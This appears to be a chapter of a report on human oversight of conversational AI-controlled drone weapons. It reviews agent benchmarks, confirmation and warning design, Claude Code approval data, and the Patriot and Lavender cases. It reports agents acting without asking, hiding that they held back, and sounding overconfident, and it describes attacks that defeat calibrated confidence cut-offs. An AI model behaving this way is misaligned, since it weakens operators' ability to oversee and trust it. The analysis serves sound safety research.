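The argument about ranks fails once new situations stop resembling the examples. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write in *When Environments Shift* that such guarantees "collapse" when this happens. This can happen without an enemy causing it. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, lists changes in the environment, changes in operators' behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as causes.

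The software can also cause the problem. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that a guarantee calibrated on a language model answering alone can fail once the model is given other models' answers. An orchestrator in which one model works from another's plan would therefore need to be calibrated on example data from the complete system.

An enemy can change the conditions on purpose. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) explains how this works in attacks on computer networks. The attacker alters the input to make the model less confident in the right answer. The cut-off was set using unaltered examples and does not change, so the system excludes the right answer more often, and its success rate can fall arbitrarily far below the promised rate.

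In the valley, a rocket crew might hide its launcher under a net and fit pipes to a farm lorry nearby. If the examples included no such trick, the model might give 0.9 to the lorry and 0.05 to the real launcher. Only the lorry would pass the cut-off of 0.3, so the drones would attack it without asking the operator.

Developers can partly prepare for such attacks. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that setting the cut-off with attacked examples can keep the success rate near its target over a range of attack strengths. This protects against attacks like those in the examples, but an enemy can look for others. A commander should therefore treat KnowNo's percentage as a result from a particular set of tests, not a guarantee for the next mission.

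### Do language models notice ambiguity and ask?

Most systems have no outside threshold like KnowNo's and leave the language model to decide when to ask. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that models often fail to ask, even when they can recognise the problem. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models often identified a question as ambiguous when told to check, but overwhelmingly answered the same kind of question directly when ambiguity wasn't mentioned. Models given retrieved background material were even less likely to ask, and an orchestrator also gives its model a great deal of background.

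The test closest to commanding drones used robot planners. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six models photographs of mostly indoor scenes with 6,069 orders that a robot should not simply carry out. The best model held back on 39.0 percent of the orders, and a planner built for robots held back on 16.5 percent. The models did best when an order named an object that was not there, holding back 41.3 percent of the time. They held back only 2.6 percent of the time when several objects fitted the description, as would happen with two launchers by one bridge. Letting one model reason for longer made it hold back less.

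Some gaps in an order become visible only after work has begun. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and let models question a simulated person. With complete information, four leading models solved 75 to 89 percent of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved 4 to 24 percent. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions covering about 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11 percent when it had only the written task. A weapon that asked all its questions before launch would probably miss many gaps too, because some facts, such as a launcher standing beside a house, are discovered only when a drone arrives, and its radio link may be down by then.

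Models do not seem to become more careful when an action has lasting effects. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask about the other, so an agent that always asks scores no better than one that always acts. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs. When models should have held back, they did so on average in 58.5 percent of cases where the action would change something and 61.8 percent where it would only produce a report. Sometimes they noticed the problem too late; seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

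*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in 20,160 runs that combined five models with four harnesses, the programs that supply a model's context and tools, much as an orchestrator does. With full instructions, 76.5 percent of runs finished the task and respected its restrictions. When the restrictions were ambiguous, 72.3 percent finished the task, but only 33.7 percent also respected the restrictions. When the instructions omitted the restrictions, no run succeeded. This last result is partly an unfair test of the models, because they had not been told the restrictions, but an operator who forgets to say "keep clear of the village" would face the same result.

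The agents asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7 percent of runs with underspecified instructions when using three of the harnesses, and in 26.6 percent when using the fourth. The harness made more difference than the model. A test officer therefore has to test the orchestrator and model together, and retest them after either changes.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that models given a tool for asking questions differed widely in how often they used it. GPT-5.2 used it in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work. None of these tests involved weapons, and later models may do better, but a buyer has no reason to assume that a capable model will ask.

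### Whether prompting and training help

Developers can make a model hold back more often by telling it to. Yeke and colleagues added written instructions and examples to a robot planner's prompt, and the share of orders on which it held back rose from 18.2 to 93.6 percent in a sample of 1,000. But the planner should have held back on every order in that sample, so one that refused everything would have scored 100 percent. The test therefore doesn't show whether the new prompt would also stop the robot from carrying out good orders.

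However, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that with prompting alone, models either asked about every query or asked vague questions that did not recover the missing information. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested robots that answer questions about their surroundings and found only superficial gains from prompting and from further training.

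Training that rewards good questions looks more promising. Trinh and colleagues gave a smaller open model 0.3 points for each question that targeted a real gap in its information, subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and added a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. The model then asked more relevant questions, found more gaps and completed more tasks. Training on database work also improved its questions about programming, and vice versa. This suggests the model learned something general about noticing missing information, though nobody knows whether it would carry over to commanding weapons.

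An armed force could try the same training with simulated missions. To set the rewards, it would have to decide how many needless questions are as bad as one missed gap, so the objection to putting a value on lives would apply here too.

### What makes a question useful

A question is worth asking only if different answers would lead to different actions. Li and colleagues train for this by rewarding each question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. *Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation* (2026) applies a similar idea to a drone. Its planner maps the ways a flight could turn out, then asks the operator yes-or-no questions chosen to rule out as many of them as possible. Three well-chosen questions can separate eight possibilities.

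Yes-or-no questions are quick, but they can leave out what the operator most needs to know. If the system asks, "Strike the launcher on the north bank?", the operator may say yes without learning that there is another launcher on the south bank. A more useful question would be, "Two launchers by the bridge. North bank, open ground. South bank, a house 40 metres away, possibly occupied. North, south, both or neither?" This takes about nine seconds to say and gives the operator the alternatives and what each would put at risk.

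The system's question should include "neither" as an answer for the same reason that KnowNo adds "an option not listed here". The system can list only what it has recognised and generated, so the operator needs a way to reject the whole list. The operator still cannot correct an omission that nobody can see, such as a second house.

The wording of a question should not suggest an answer. "The northern one, correct?" is easier to agree with than to check, which encourages automation bias. The order of the options can have a similar effect. When several actions would be acceptable, KnowNo lists them in order of the model's confidence and asks the person to choose the highest acceptable one. This does no harm when a robot is choosing between two soft drinks, but with targets it could bias the operator toward the model's top-ranked target. Listing targets from north to south would avoid this.

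The system should resolve some ambiguities without asking the operator. A drone, for example, should not need to ask whether it may fly around a tree. *AmbiK* (2025), a set of 2,000 pairs of kitchen orders, separates ambiguities of personal preference, common sense and safety. By its standard, a good robot asks about some and resolves others by itself.

The system must also ask before it takes any action that depends on the answer. In the example that illustrates *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent asks after a first attempt fails for lack of information. That order is fine for a search form, but not for a drone strike, which cannot be undone.

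### When no answer comes

A weapon should never treat an operator's silence as approval. The operator may not reply because the link is down, they did not hear the question, or they are under fire. Clark and Brennan note that people easily misread delays in conversation, and give the example of Romeo, who killed himself when the drugged Juliet failed to respond.

The ask-or-act formula can favour a strike because the operator cannot be reached. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance of a wrong reading, so the expected harm of acting is 150, and each minute of delay adds 20 to the harm of waiting. If the system expects the link to stay down for ten minutes, the harm of waiting is 200, and the formula favours a strike. An enemy who jammed the radio could make the system strike when it would otherwise have asked, even though nothing about the target had changed. This is a strong reason to put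 the rule for silence on the fixed list, where the harm of delay cannot override it.

For the valley, a sensible default is to hold fire on the target in question and continue any searching that does not depend on the answer. If fuel runs low, the drones should return. They should also report what they left undone and why. Liu and colleagues found that in 17.8 percent of the runs where agents should have held back, the agents did so without telling the user.

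Holding fire can be the wrong default when incoming missiles leave the operator no time to reply. An advance control directive of the kind Devitt proposes could list the threats the system may engage without an answer, so that it does not have to infer permission from silence.

The operator may also answer after the vehicles have moved, when "north" may no longer refer to the vehicle they had in mind. Each question should therefore expire after a set time. If the answer comes later, the system should describe the current scene and ask again.

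## Confirming an order: readbacks, warnings and routine approval

A system that misreads an order with high confidence will not ask for clarification, so designers add checks that run regardless of the system's confidence. A readback restates the order as the system interpreted it. A warning tells the operator about a hazard. A confirmation prompt asks the operator to approve an action before the system carries it out. These checks catch different errors, but people often confuse them because each appears as a message just before something happens.

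| Check | Example | Can catch | Cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readback | "Launcher, north bank, one weapon." | An order the system misheard or misinterpreted | A bad order the system understood correctly |
| Warning | "People 40 metres from the launcher." | A hazard the operator did not know about | A hazard the sensors missed |
| Confirmation prompt | "Ready to strike. Approve?" | Any mistake the operator notices | Any mistake the operator lacks the time or information to notice |

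A system could put the readback, the warning and the request for approval into one message, such as "Launcher, north bank, people nearby, approve?", and accept a single "yes". This saves a few seconds, but nobody can tell afterwards what the operator checked. The operator may have listened for the location and missed the warning.

### How often people miss a wrong readback

Air traffic control has long relied on readbacks. Pilots repeat every instruction that affects the aircraft's movement, such as a new altitude or heading, and the controller listens for mistakes. In American studies from the 1990s, pilots made about one readback error an hour on each radio frequency. A later study of controllers who handle aircraft near airports found that 6 percent of readbacks contained errors and that controllers missed 92 percent of those errors. At these rates, controllers would miss about 55 wrong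 readbacks in every 1,000 instructions.

The later study's counting method may explain much of why its result differs from those of the earlier studies, and a small readback error doesn't necessarily endanger anyone. The 92 percent figure is therefore a poor forecast for weapon operators, but it does show that trained professionals can hear a wrong readback and continue without correcting it.

In an analysis of 386 reports of communication errors between pilots and air traffic controllers, the most common contributing factors were similar call signs on one frequency, pilots who heard the instruction they expected, and overworked controllers. An operator with eight numbered drones, a firm idea of what should happen next and a battle going on nearby would face all three. Some controllers also gave the wrong instruction and didn't notice the mistake when the pilot repeated it accurately. Similarly,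 an operator who says "north bank" but means the south bank could miss the error when the system repeats "north bank".

Errors also became more common as controllers' messages became more complex, so researchers recommended shorter ones. That advice is hard to follow in conversational tasking, where one sentence may contain a goal, several limits and an order of priority. The system could divide its readback into target, area and limits, and wait for an answer to each. At five seconds for each part and two for each reply, this would take 21 seconds, a reasonable delay for an order that governs half an hour of flying.

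A pilot who reads back an altitude is usually the person who will fly to it. In an orchestrator, one program may produce the readback while another plans the mission. If the system only repeats "keep clear of the village", the readback will be accurate but useless, because it gives no distance. A useful readback is drawn from the plan the drones will follow and states its numbers: "No strikes within 500 metres of the houses. Four strikes at most. Mission ends at 14:30." Conventional software could insert these values into fixed sentences, which would avoid the risk of a language model misdescribing the plan.

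Researchers are developing software that compares pilots' readbacks with controllers' instructions. Similar software could check that a number the operator spoke matches the number in the plan. It could not check whether the operator had meant to say 500 metres, so the operator would still have to listen to the readback.

### Attention fades with repetition

Operators may listen closely to the first readback of a shift and hardly at all to the fiftieth. Psychologists call this weakening of attention to a repeated signal habituation, and it can begin almost at once. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports brain scans in which activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a computer security warning and continued to fall after that.

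Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed the effect for longer, scanning 15 people and tracking their eyes on five consecutive days. On average, people's eyes settled on about nine points of a warning on the first day and just over seven by the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the five days.

A brain scan cannot show whether people act on a warning, so the researchers also ran a field experiment. They built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a message listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and knew they could lose course credit for recommending too many dangerous apps. At first they rejected 87 percent of the apps that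 requested a forbidden permission. After three weeks, students who always saw the message in the same design rejected 55 percent.

The students saw fewer than five of these messages a day, so people can become habituated to warnings without seeing many of them. But inattention may not be the only cause, because the apps were safe and some students may have concluded from experience that ignoring the message did no harm. A weapon operator could reach the same conclusion if nobody ever told them what each strike had hit.

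Another group of students saw a message whose appearance kept changing among 16 variations, half of them animated. They still rejected 76 percent of the forbidden apps after three weeks. Changing the design therefore prevented about two thirds of the decline, a large effect for something that adds almost no time. The experiment ended after 15 working days, though, and operators might get used to the changes during a deployment of several months.

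Other designs force people to look before they respond. In a study that Vance and colleagues review, people ignored a security message less often in risky situations when the option buttons changed places at random. Moving buttons would be dangerous for some weapon controls, because an operator who needs to stop an attack should find the stop button in its usual place. A designer could vary the approval messages and keep the stop controls fixed.

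### When people heed a warning

People do not ignore every warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) examined more than 25 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome during ordinary use. Users dismissed only 7 percent of Firefox's malware warnings and 23 percent of Chrome's. Akhawe and Felt argue that earlier lab studies made people look more careless than they are, partly because participants felt safe in the lab or wanted to finish the task.

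Users were much less careful with warnings that a browser could not verify a website's identity. They dismissed 33 percent of these in Firefox and 70 percent in Chrome. Nearly all the warnings about malicious software were correct, whereas a harmless error in a website's setup often triggers an identity warning. Chrome also repeated the warning at every visit, while Firefox could remember that a user had accepted the site. Akhawe and Felt suspect that repetition tired Chrome's users, but they could not separate this cause from others. Up to 15 points of the 37-point gap might be because Chrome did not let users dismiss the warning on certain important sites.

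If drones warn of "possible civilians" at every farm building, the operator may soon start ignoring the warning. But if the software warns only when civilians are almost certainly present, it will miss some. A system could report how many people it detects and their distance, and reserve the alarm for people inside the area the weapon would affect.

Asking "Are you sure?" a second time seems to achieve little. Firefox users had to click three times to get past an identity warning, and 84 percent of those who made the first two clicks also made the third. Chrome required two clicks to dismiss a warning about malicious software and Firefox required one, yet Chrome users dismissed these warnings more often.

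Expertise may not help much either. Linux users dismissed 35 percent of Firefox's warnings about fraudulent websites, against 9 percent for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against fraud. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people with more technical skill may be more willing to take the risk. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from Airbus and Boeing aircraft that the interface contributes to automation bias even among users as highly trained as pilots. An armed force should therefore not count on training to make up for a poor confirmation prompt.

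After Google redesigned Chrome's identity warning to steer people towards the safe choice, the share who heeded it rose from 37 to 62 percent. The same techniques could steer a weapon operator towards approval if the designer made "approve" the largest and brightest button, or the system worded its request persuasively.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

Operators of conversational weapons will probably see more approval requests than warnings, and the closest large dataset comes from programmers. Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, has traditionally asked permission before running them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests.

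That figure does not prove carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 98 percent of requests if 98 percent were sound. To test whether people were checking, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in only 13.6 percent of sessions. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

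An automated checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped six that it had allowed. Using both checks would have blocked 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than the automated checker alone.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most requests with the checker, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Someone deciding whether to kill people would presumably take more care. But the decline within a session resembles what happened to the students in the app store, and it occurred among professionals who knew they were being evaluated.

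About 62 percent of users had also, at some point, turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for a broad class of commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. If a weapon requires approval too often, its users will probably press for a similar setting. A test officer should find out whether the weapon has such a setting and who can change it.

By contrast, when Claude Code presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39 percent of the time. This suggests that people engage more with one substantial proposal than with a series of small requests. It does not show that they are good at finding errors in plans, because some of the objections may have been about taste. In the valley, the operator might examine a single plan for searching both ends more closely than 30 requests to move individual drones.

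### Patriot: trust in a system that usually works

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as attacking missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the equipment for telling friend from foe had performed very poorly and that batteries were poorly connected to other units. It also found that the system's operation was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

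The automation made sense because a crew under heavy missile attack has no time to debate each target. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights over the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

With such a ratio, even a very accurate system can produce alarms that are mostly false. Suppose it mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. It would raise 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so more than four in five would be false. An operator who knew only that the system classified 99.9 percent of flights correctly might trust every alarm. If it mistook one flight in 10,000, about a third of the alarms would still be false.

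Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, warned in a 2004 paper that decision aids for time-critical work can encourage automation bias. A confirmation button alone would not have solved this on the Patriot console, because an operator who sees only a symbol marked "missile" has nothing to check it against. The Board recommended giving operators more control, but said this would also require changes to the software, displays and training.

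Another approach is to restrict what the system may shoot at, which does not depend on an operator staying alert. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriots were firing at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the sky. He said that if they could not tell a plane from a missile, they needed much more restrictive rules.

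### Lavender: a human check of 20 seconds

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that Israel's military had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza for assassination. *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) summarises the claims, which came from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known militants, using data such as phone records and social media connections. At one point its list reportedly contained as many as 37,000 people, although officers knew that about one identification in ten was wrong.

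One source, an officer, described the human role as a "rubber stamp". The officer said they normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male (report quoted in Longreads, 2024).

The IDF, Israel's military, rejected this account. It said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists, and that the "system" was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm for each target.

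Meyer could not verify the officers' accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims unless Israel gives them access to its systems. The IDF and the officers disagree about what Lavender was, but they conflict less directly over the 20 seconds. The IDF described its rules and the officer described their own practice, so the rules could have required an independent examination even if it lasted only 20 seconds.

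If the officer's account is accurate, the check was too short and poorly suited to catching the likely error. Checking whether a target is male catches a mistake only when the system has marked a woman. It would not reveal that a man's phone records resembled a militant's because he worked in civil defence. If one in ten people on a list of 37,000 were wrongly marked, that would be 3,700 people, and most of the men among them would pass the check.

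The length of the list also gives officers a reason to hurry. 37,000 checks take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and almost 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. According to The Conversation, an Israeli intelligence source had already told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". Once software can propose targets faster than people can examine them, a commander has to limit the number of proposals, add reviewers or accept weaker checks.

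### Two hundred approvals in one shift

The same pressure could build up over the valley without anyone intending it. If the orchestrator asks the operator to approve 200 actions in a shift and 2 percent of them are wrong, the operator has four wrong actions to catch. How many the operator approves by mistake depends on how well they check.

| Share of wrong actions the operator catches | Wrong actions that get through |
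|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 |
| 30% | 2.8 |
| 13.6%, as in the Claude Code test | about 3.5 |

Approving 200 requests in a shift takes an operator about 67 minutes at 20 seconds each. At two minutes each, it would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, leaving almost no time for anything else.

The averages understate the risk even with the good operator. If each of the four wrong actions has a 10 percent chance of being approved, at least one will be approved in about 34 percent of shifts. For the operator who catches only 30 percent of wrong actions, the figure is over 99 percent. In both cases the log would contain 200 human decisions, and an investigator could not tell from the number of approvals which operator had been paying attention. A commander would need trials with planted errors to find out.

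### What better checks would cost

Asking for confirmation less often is the most promising remedy. Suppose 180 of the 200 requests are for routine movements and 20 are for strikes. If movements no longer needed confirmation, the operator could spend two minutes on each strike and finish in 40 minutes, 27 fewer than before. Some evidence suggests that people would also be more alert. In one experiment that Vance and colleagues review, showing a message more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to a third.

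The saving carries a risk, because at the same error rate 3.6 of the four wrong actions would be movements that nobody had approved. Most would only waste fuel, but one might send an armed drone to the village end of the valley. A graded system would let routine movements proceed, show them on a map, and ask the operator to approve any that would cross a line near the houses. Whoever draws that line decides which movements the operator judges, so the commander should approve it before the mission.

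The system can also ask the operator to state the target instead of saying yes. It might say, "Name the vehicle and the nearest building", and compare the answer with its own plan. Unlike saying yes, this requires the operator to have looked at the video. It works only if the system withholds its own description until the operator has answered, so that the operator can't just repeat it. If each answer takes 15 seconds, 20 strikes take five minutes longer. The extra clicks in Firefox are a reason to be cautious about any added step, but those clicks did not require users to know anything. Armed forces would still need to test the method on weapon operators, and speech-recognition errors would cause some false mismatches.

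A second person could also check each strike. If two people each catch 30 percent of errors independently, together they catch 51 percent, and about two of the original four wrong actions get through instead of 2.8. Two people who each catch 90 percent would let through only 0.04. Independence is hard to achieve, though. Two people looking at the same screen may believe the same wrong label, and each may relax because the other is checking. The second person should therefore work from the video without seeing the system's recommendation or the first person's answer.

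| Arrangement | Total working time per shift | Delay to each strike |
|---|---|---|
| Approve all 200 requests, 20 seconds each | 67 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Approve only the 20 strikes, 2 minutes each | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |
| The same, with the operator stating the target | 45 minutes | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| The same, with a second person repeating the check | 90 minutes across two people | 2 minutes 15 seconds if they work at once, 4 minutes 30 seconds in turn |

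The delays matter because the scene can change. A launcher driving at 30 km/h covers more than a kilometre in two and a quarter minutes, so somebody has to check the scene again just before the weapon is released. None of the slower arrangements would work against incoming missiles.

Rest helps too. In the app-store experiment, a day or more without the messages roughly doubled the odds that a student would reject the next dangerous app, although the estimate is imprecise. A unit could rotate its operators between approving strikes and other work, but it would need to train more of them.

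The Claude Code results also suggest that software could do the checking, which would take none of the operator's time. The automated checker did far better than the testers, but those tests concerned computer commands. A checker that relied on the same recognition software as the drones would make the same mistakes about launchers and lorries. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. For a weapon, the safer arrangement is a checker that can block a strike but cannot approve one. It could stop some of the errors that a tired operator would miss, and a person would still have to decide on every strike.

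## Reading the system's answers: fluent wording and misplaced trust

Even an operator who decides on every strike relies mostly on the system's reports, and the wording of those reports can sway the decision independently of their content. Suppose the recognition software gives a 60 percent chance that an object on the north bank is a rocket launcher. The language model might report this as "Possible launcher, north bank" or as "I've located a rocket launcher on the north bank, parked under the trees with its tubes facing west." Both reports come from the same uncertain detection, but most operators would probably feel surer after the longer one.

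When people listen to each other, they learn to take ease, detail and assurance as signs of knowledge. This is reasonable, because a scout who has seen a launcher can usually describe it readily, while one who is guessing tends to hesitate. A language model produces fluent, detailed text just as easily when it is wrong.

### What the model knows and what users think it knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how badly these signs mislead people. They gave 301 people quiz questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. As in normal use, the participants saw the model's sentences but not its confidence score for each answer.

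A model's confidence in its answers can differ from its actual accuracy, and so can people's confidence in the model. The calibration gap is the difference between these two errors. To measure each error, the researchers grouped answers by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers, and averaged the differences. People's error was much larger, mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy.

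The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the models' internal confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how well readers' confidence does. The measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The models' internal confidence scored 75 to 78 percent, while people who read the explanations scored about 59 or 60. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that their explanations did not convey.

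People trusted answers more when they came with longer explanations, and trusted bare answers with a few words about certainty least. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The long explanations did not help people spot errors, though. People scored 54 percent with them and 57 percent with the bare answers. A commander who asks for more detail before approving a strike may therefore become more confident in the report without becoming better at judging it.

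These models are now old, and newer ones may produce better-worded answers. But people's response to a long explanation probably depends little on which model wrote it.

### One hundred reports from the valley

Suppose the system sends the operator 100 reports of launchers, of which 70 are true. The operator accepts 85 but cannot tell the true reports from the false ones. On average, 25 or 26 of the accepted reports (30 percent) will be false, and 10 or 11 of the rejected ones will be true.

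An operator who learned that the system was right only 70 percent of the time might accept 70 of every 100 reports instead of all of them. Their overall trust would then match the system's accuracy, but if they couldn't tell true reports from false ones, they would still accept about 21 false reports and would now reject about 21 true ones. They could reduce both errors at once only by getting better at telling the two apart.

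| Chance of rating a right report above a wrong one | If the operator accepts 85 | If the operator accepts 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 25.5 false accepted, 10.5 true rejected | 21 false accepted, 21 true rejected |
| 59% (people reading explanations) | about 24 and 9 | about 19 and 19 |
| 75% (the models' own confidence) | about 20 and 5 | about 14 and 14 |

The lower two rows assume that the operator's confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right reports and one for wrong reports. On that assumption, people reading ordinary explanations do only slightly better than chance.

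More accurate software would help more than better wording. If 95 reports in 100 were right, even an operator who accepted everything would accept only five false ones. But those five might be harder to catch. In a 2016 review, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

### Confident wording and plain statements

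Language models from 2023 rarely expressed doubt unless asked. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) prompted nine of them to state how sure they were, and 47 percent of the confidently worded answers were wrong. The researchers then showed 25 people the openings of answers about obscure capital cities. People relied on the answer about 90 percent of the time when it began with something like "I'm certain", and looked it up themselves about 90 percent of the time when it began with something like "I'm not sure".

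They also relied on plain statements such as "The answer is" nearly 90 percent of the time. An operator may therefore trust "Launcher found" almost as much as "I am certain this is a launcher", although the designer may have meant the shorter wording to be neutral.

In a longer game, where participants learned after each round whether they had chosen well, early answers that were wrong but confidently worded did lasting harm to participants' choices. One group saw five such answers in the first 20. The wording then matched the answers' accuracy for 30 rounds, but participants chose correctly in only 86 percent of them. Another group, which had seen five right answers worded doubtfully, recovered to 98 percent. Each group had only 25 people, so the figures are rough, but the result is a reason to be careful with an operator's first missions on new software.

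Training may be one cause of the confident wording. Developers often train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and Zhou and colleagues found that people chose answers expressing doubt slightly less often. A scoring model trained on such choices gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements expressing confidence and −1.86 for those expressing doubt. If an armed force trained its system on operators' ratings of reports, it could teach the system to leave uncertainty out of its reports.

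Steyvers and colleagues suggest that another possible cause is models' tendency to generate text that supports an answer they have already given. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) similarly reports that models gave higher confidence to answers presented as their own than to answers presented as the user's. Their confidence also matched accuracy less well when the answers were presented as their own. Asking the same model "Are you sure?" is therefore a weak check on its report.

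### Whether people learn from experience

Operators might learn when to trust a system by using it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in conversations about science, logic and probability questions. They told a model which answer to argue for, so some participants had an assistant that was always right and others had one that was always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and the one that was always wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time.

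Without this feedback, the figures were 38 percent for the helpful assistant and 48 percent for the unhelpful one. Even feedback gave limited protection. In one experiment, people who had just seen their assistant give four wrong answers in a row still accepted its fifth answer 61 percent of the time. They had been least sure about the fifth question, and operators are also most likely to want help when they are unsure.

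The model had instructions to persuade, so these rates do not predict how often an operator would believe an ordinary orchestrator. The need for feedback probably does apply to operators. An operator over the valley may never find out whether a burnt-out vehicle was a launcher, and a hundred missions without such feedback could build trust without improving judgment. Training in simulation could provide it, if instructors reveal the answers promptly and include cases where the system is wrong.

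Participants in all these experiments read text. Spoken reports may have a stronger or weaker effect. A synthetic voice can sound equally calm whether the report is right or wrong, and a listener cannot glance back at a doubtful word. Armed forces that plan to use speech would need to run such tests with spoken reports.

### Evidence from military tasks

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each respondent had either seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random.

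Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased. Horowitz and Kahn combined respondents' knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. They estimated that people at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The figure peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent at the top. They argue that people who know a little about AI overestimate it, then learn its limits as they find out more.

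This is only a modest reason to doubt that a short introductory course will make operators careful. Respondents were not assigned to learn about AI, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways. Only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the survey included few experts. Changing an answer was also not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right.

In a later experiment using the same task, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. Cadets also followed advisers described as well tested almost twice as often as those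 described as still in testing, while the public followed both at nearly the same rate.

This is encouraging, but military education may not be the cause. The public survey took place in 2022 and the cadets' in 2025, when people had much more experience with AI. The cadets also changed their answers less often overall, so part of their advantage may have come from reluctance to take any advice.

Survey responses can show which features of advice make people more or less willing to follow it, but not how often a trained operator would err. Such an operator knows the equipment, may have worked for hours and may kill someone by choosing wrongly. Cadets are closer to that operator, but these cadets were answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit. The advice in both experiments was a bare recommendation, so neither tested the effect of a fluent explanation or a conversation.

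### Rejecting good advice

An operator who distrusts the system can also cause deaths. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. An operator in the valley who dismissed a correct warning about people beside a launcher would make the same kind of error.

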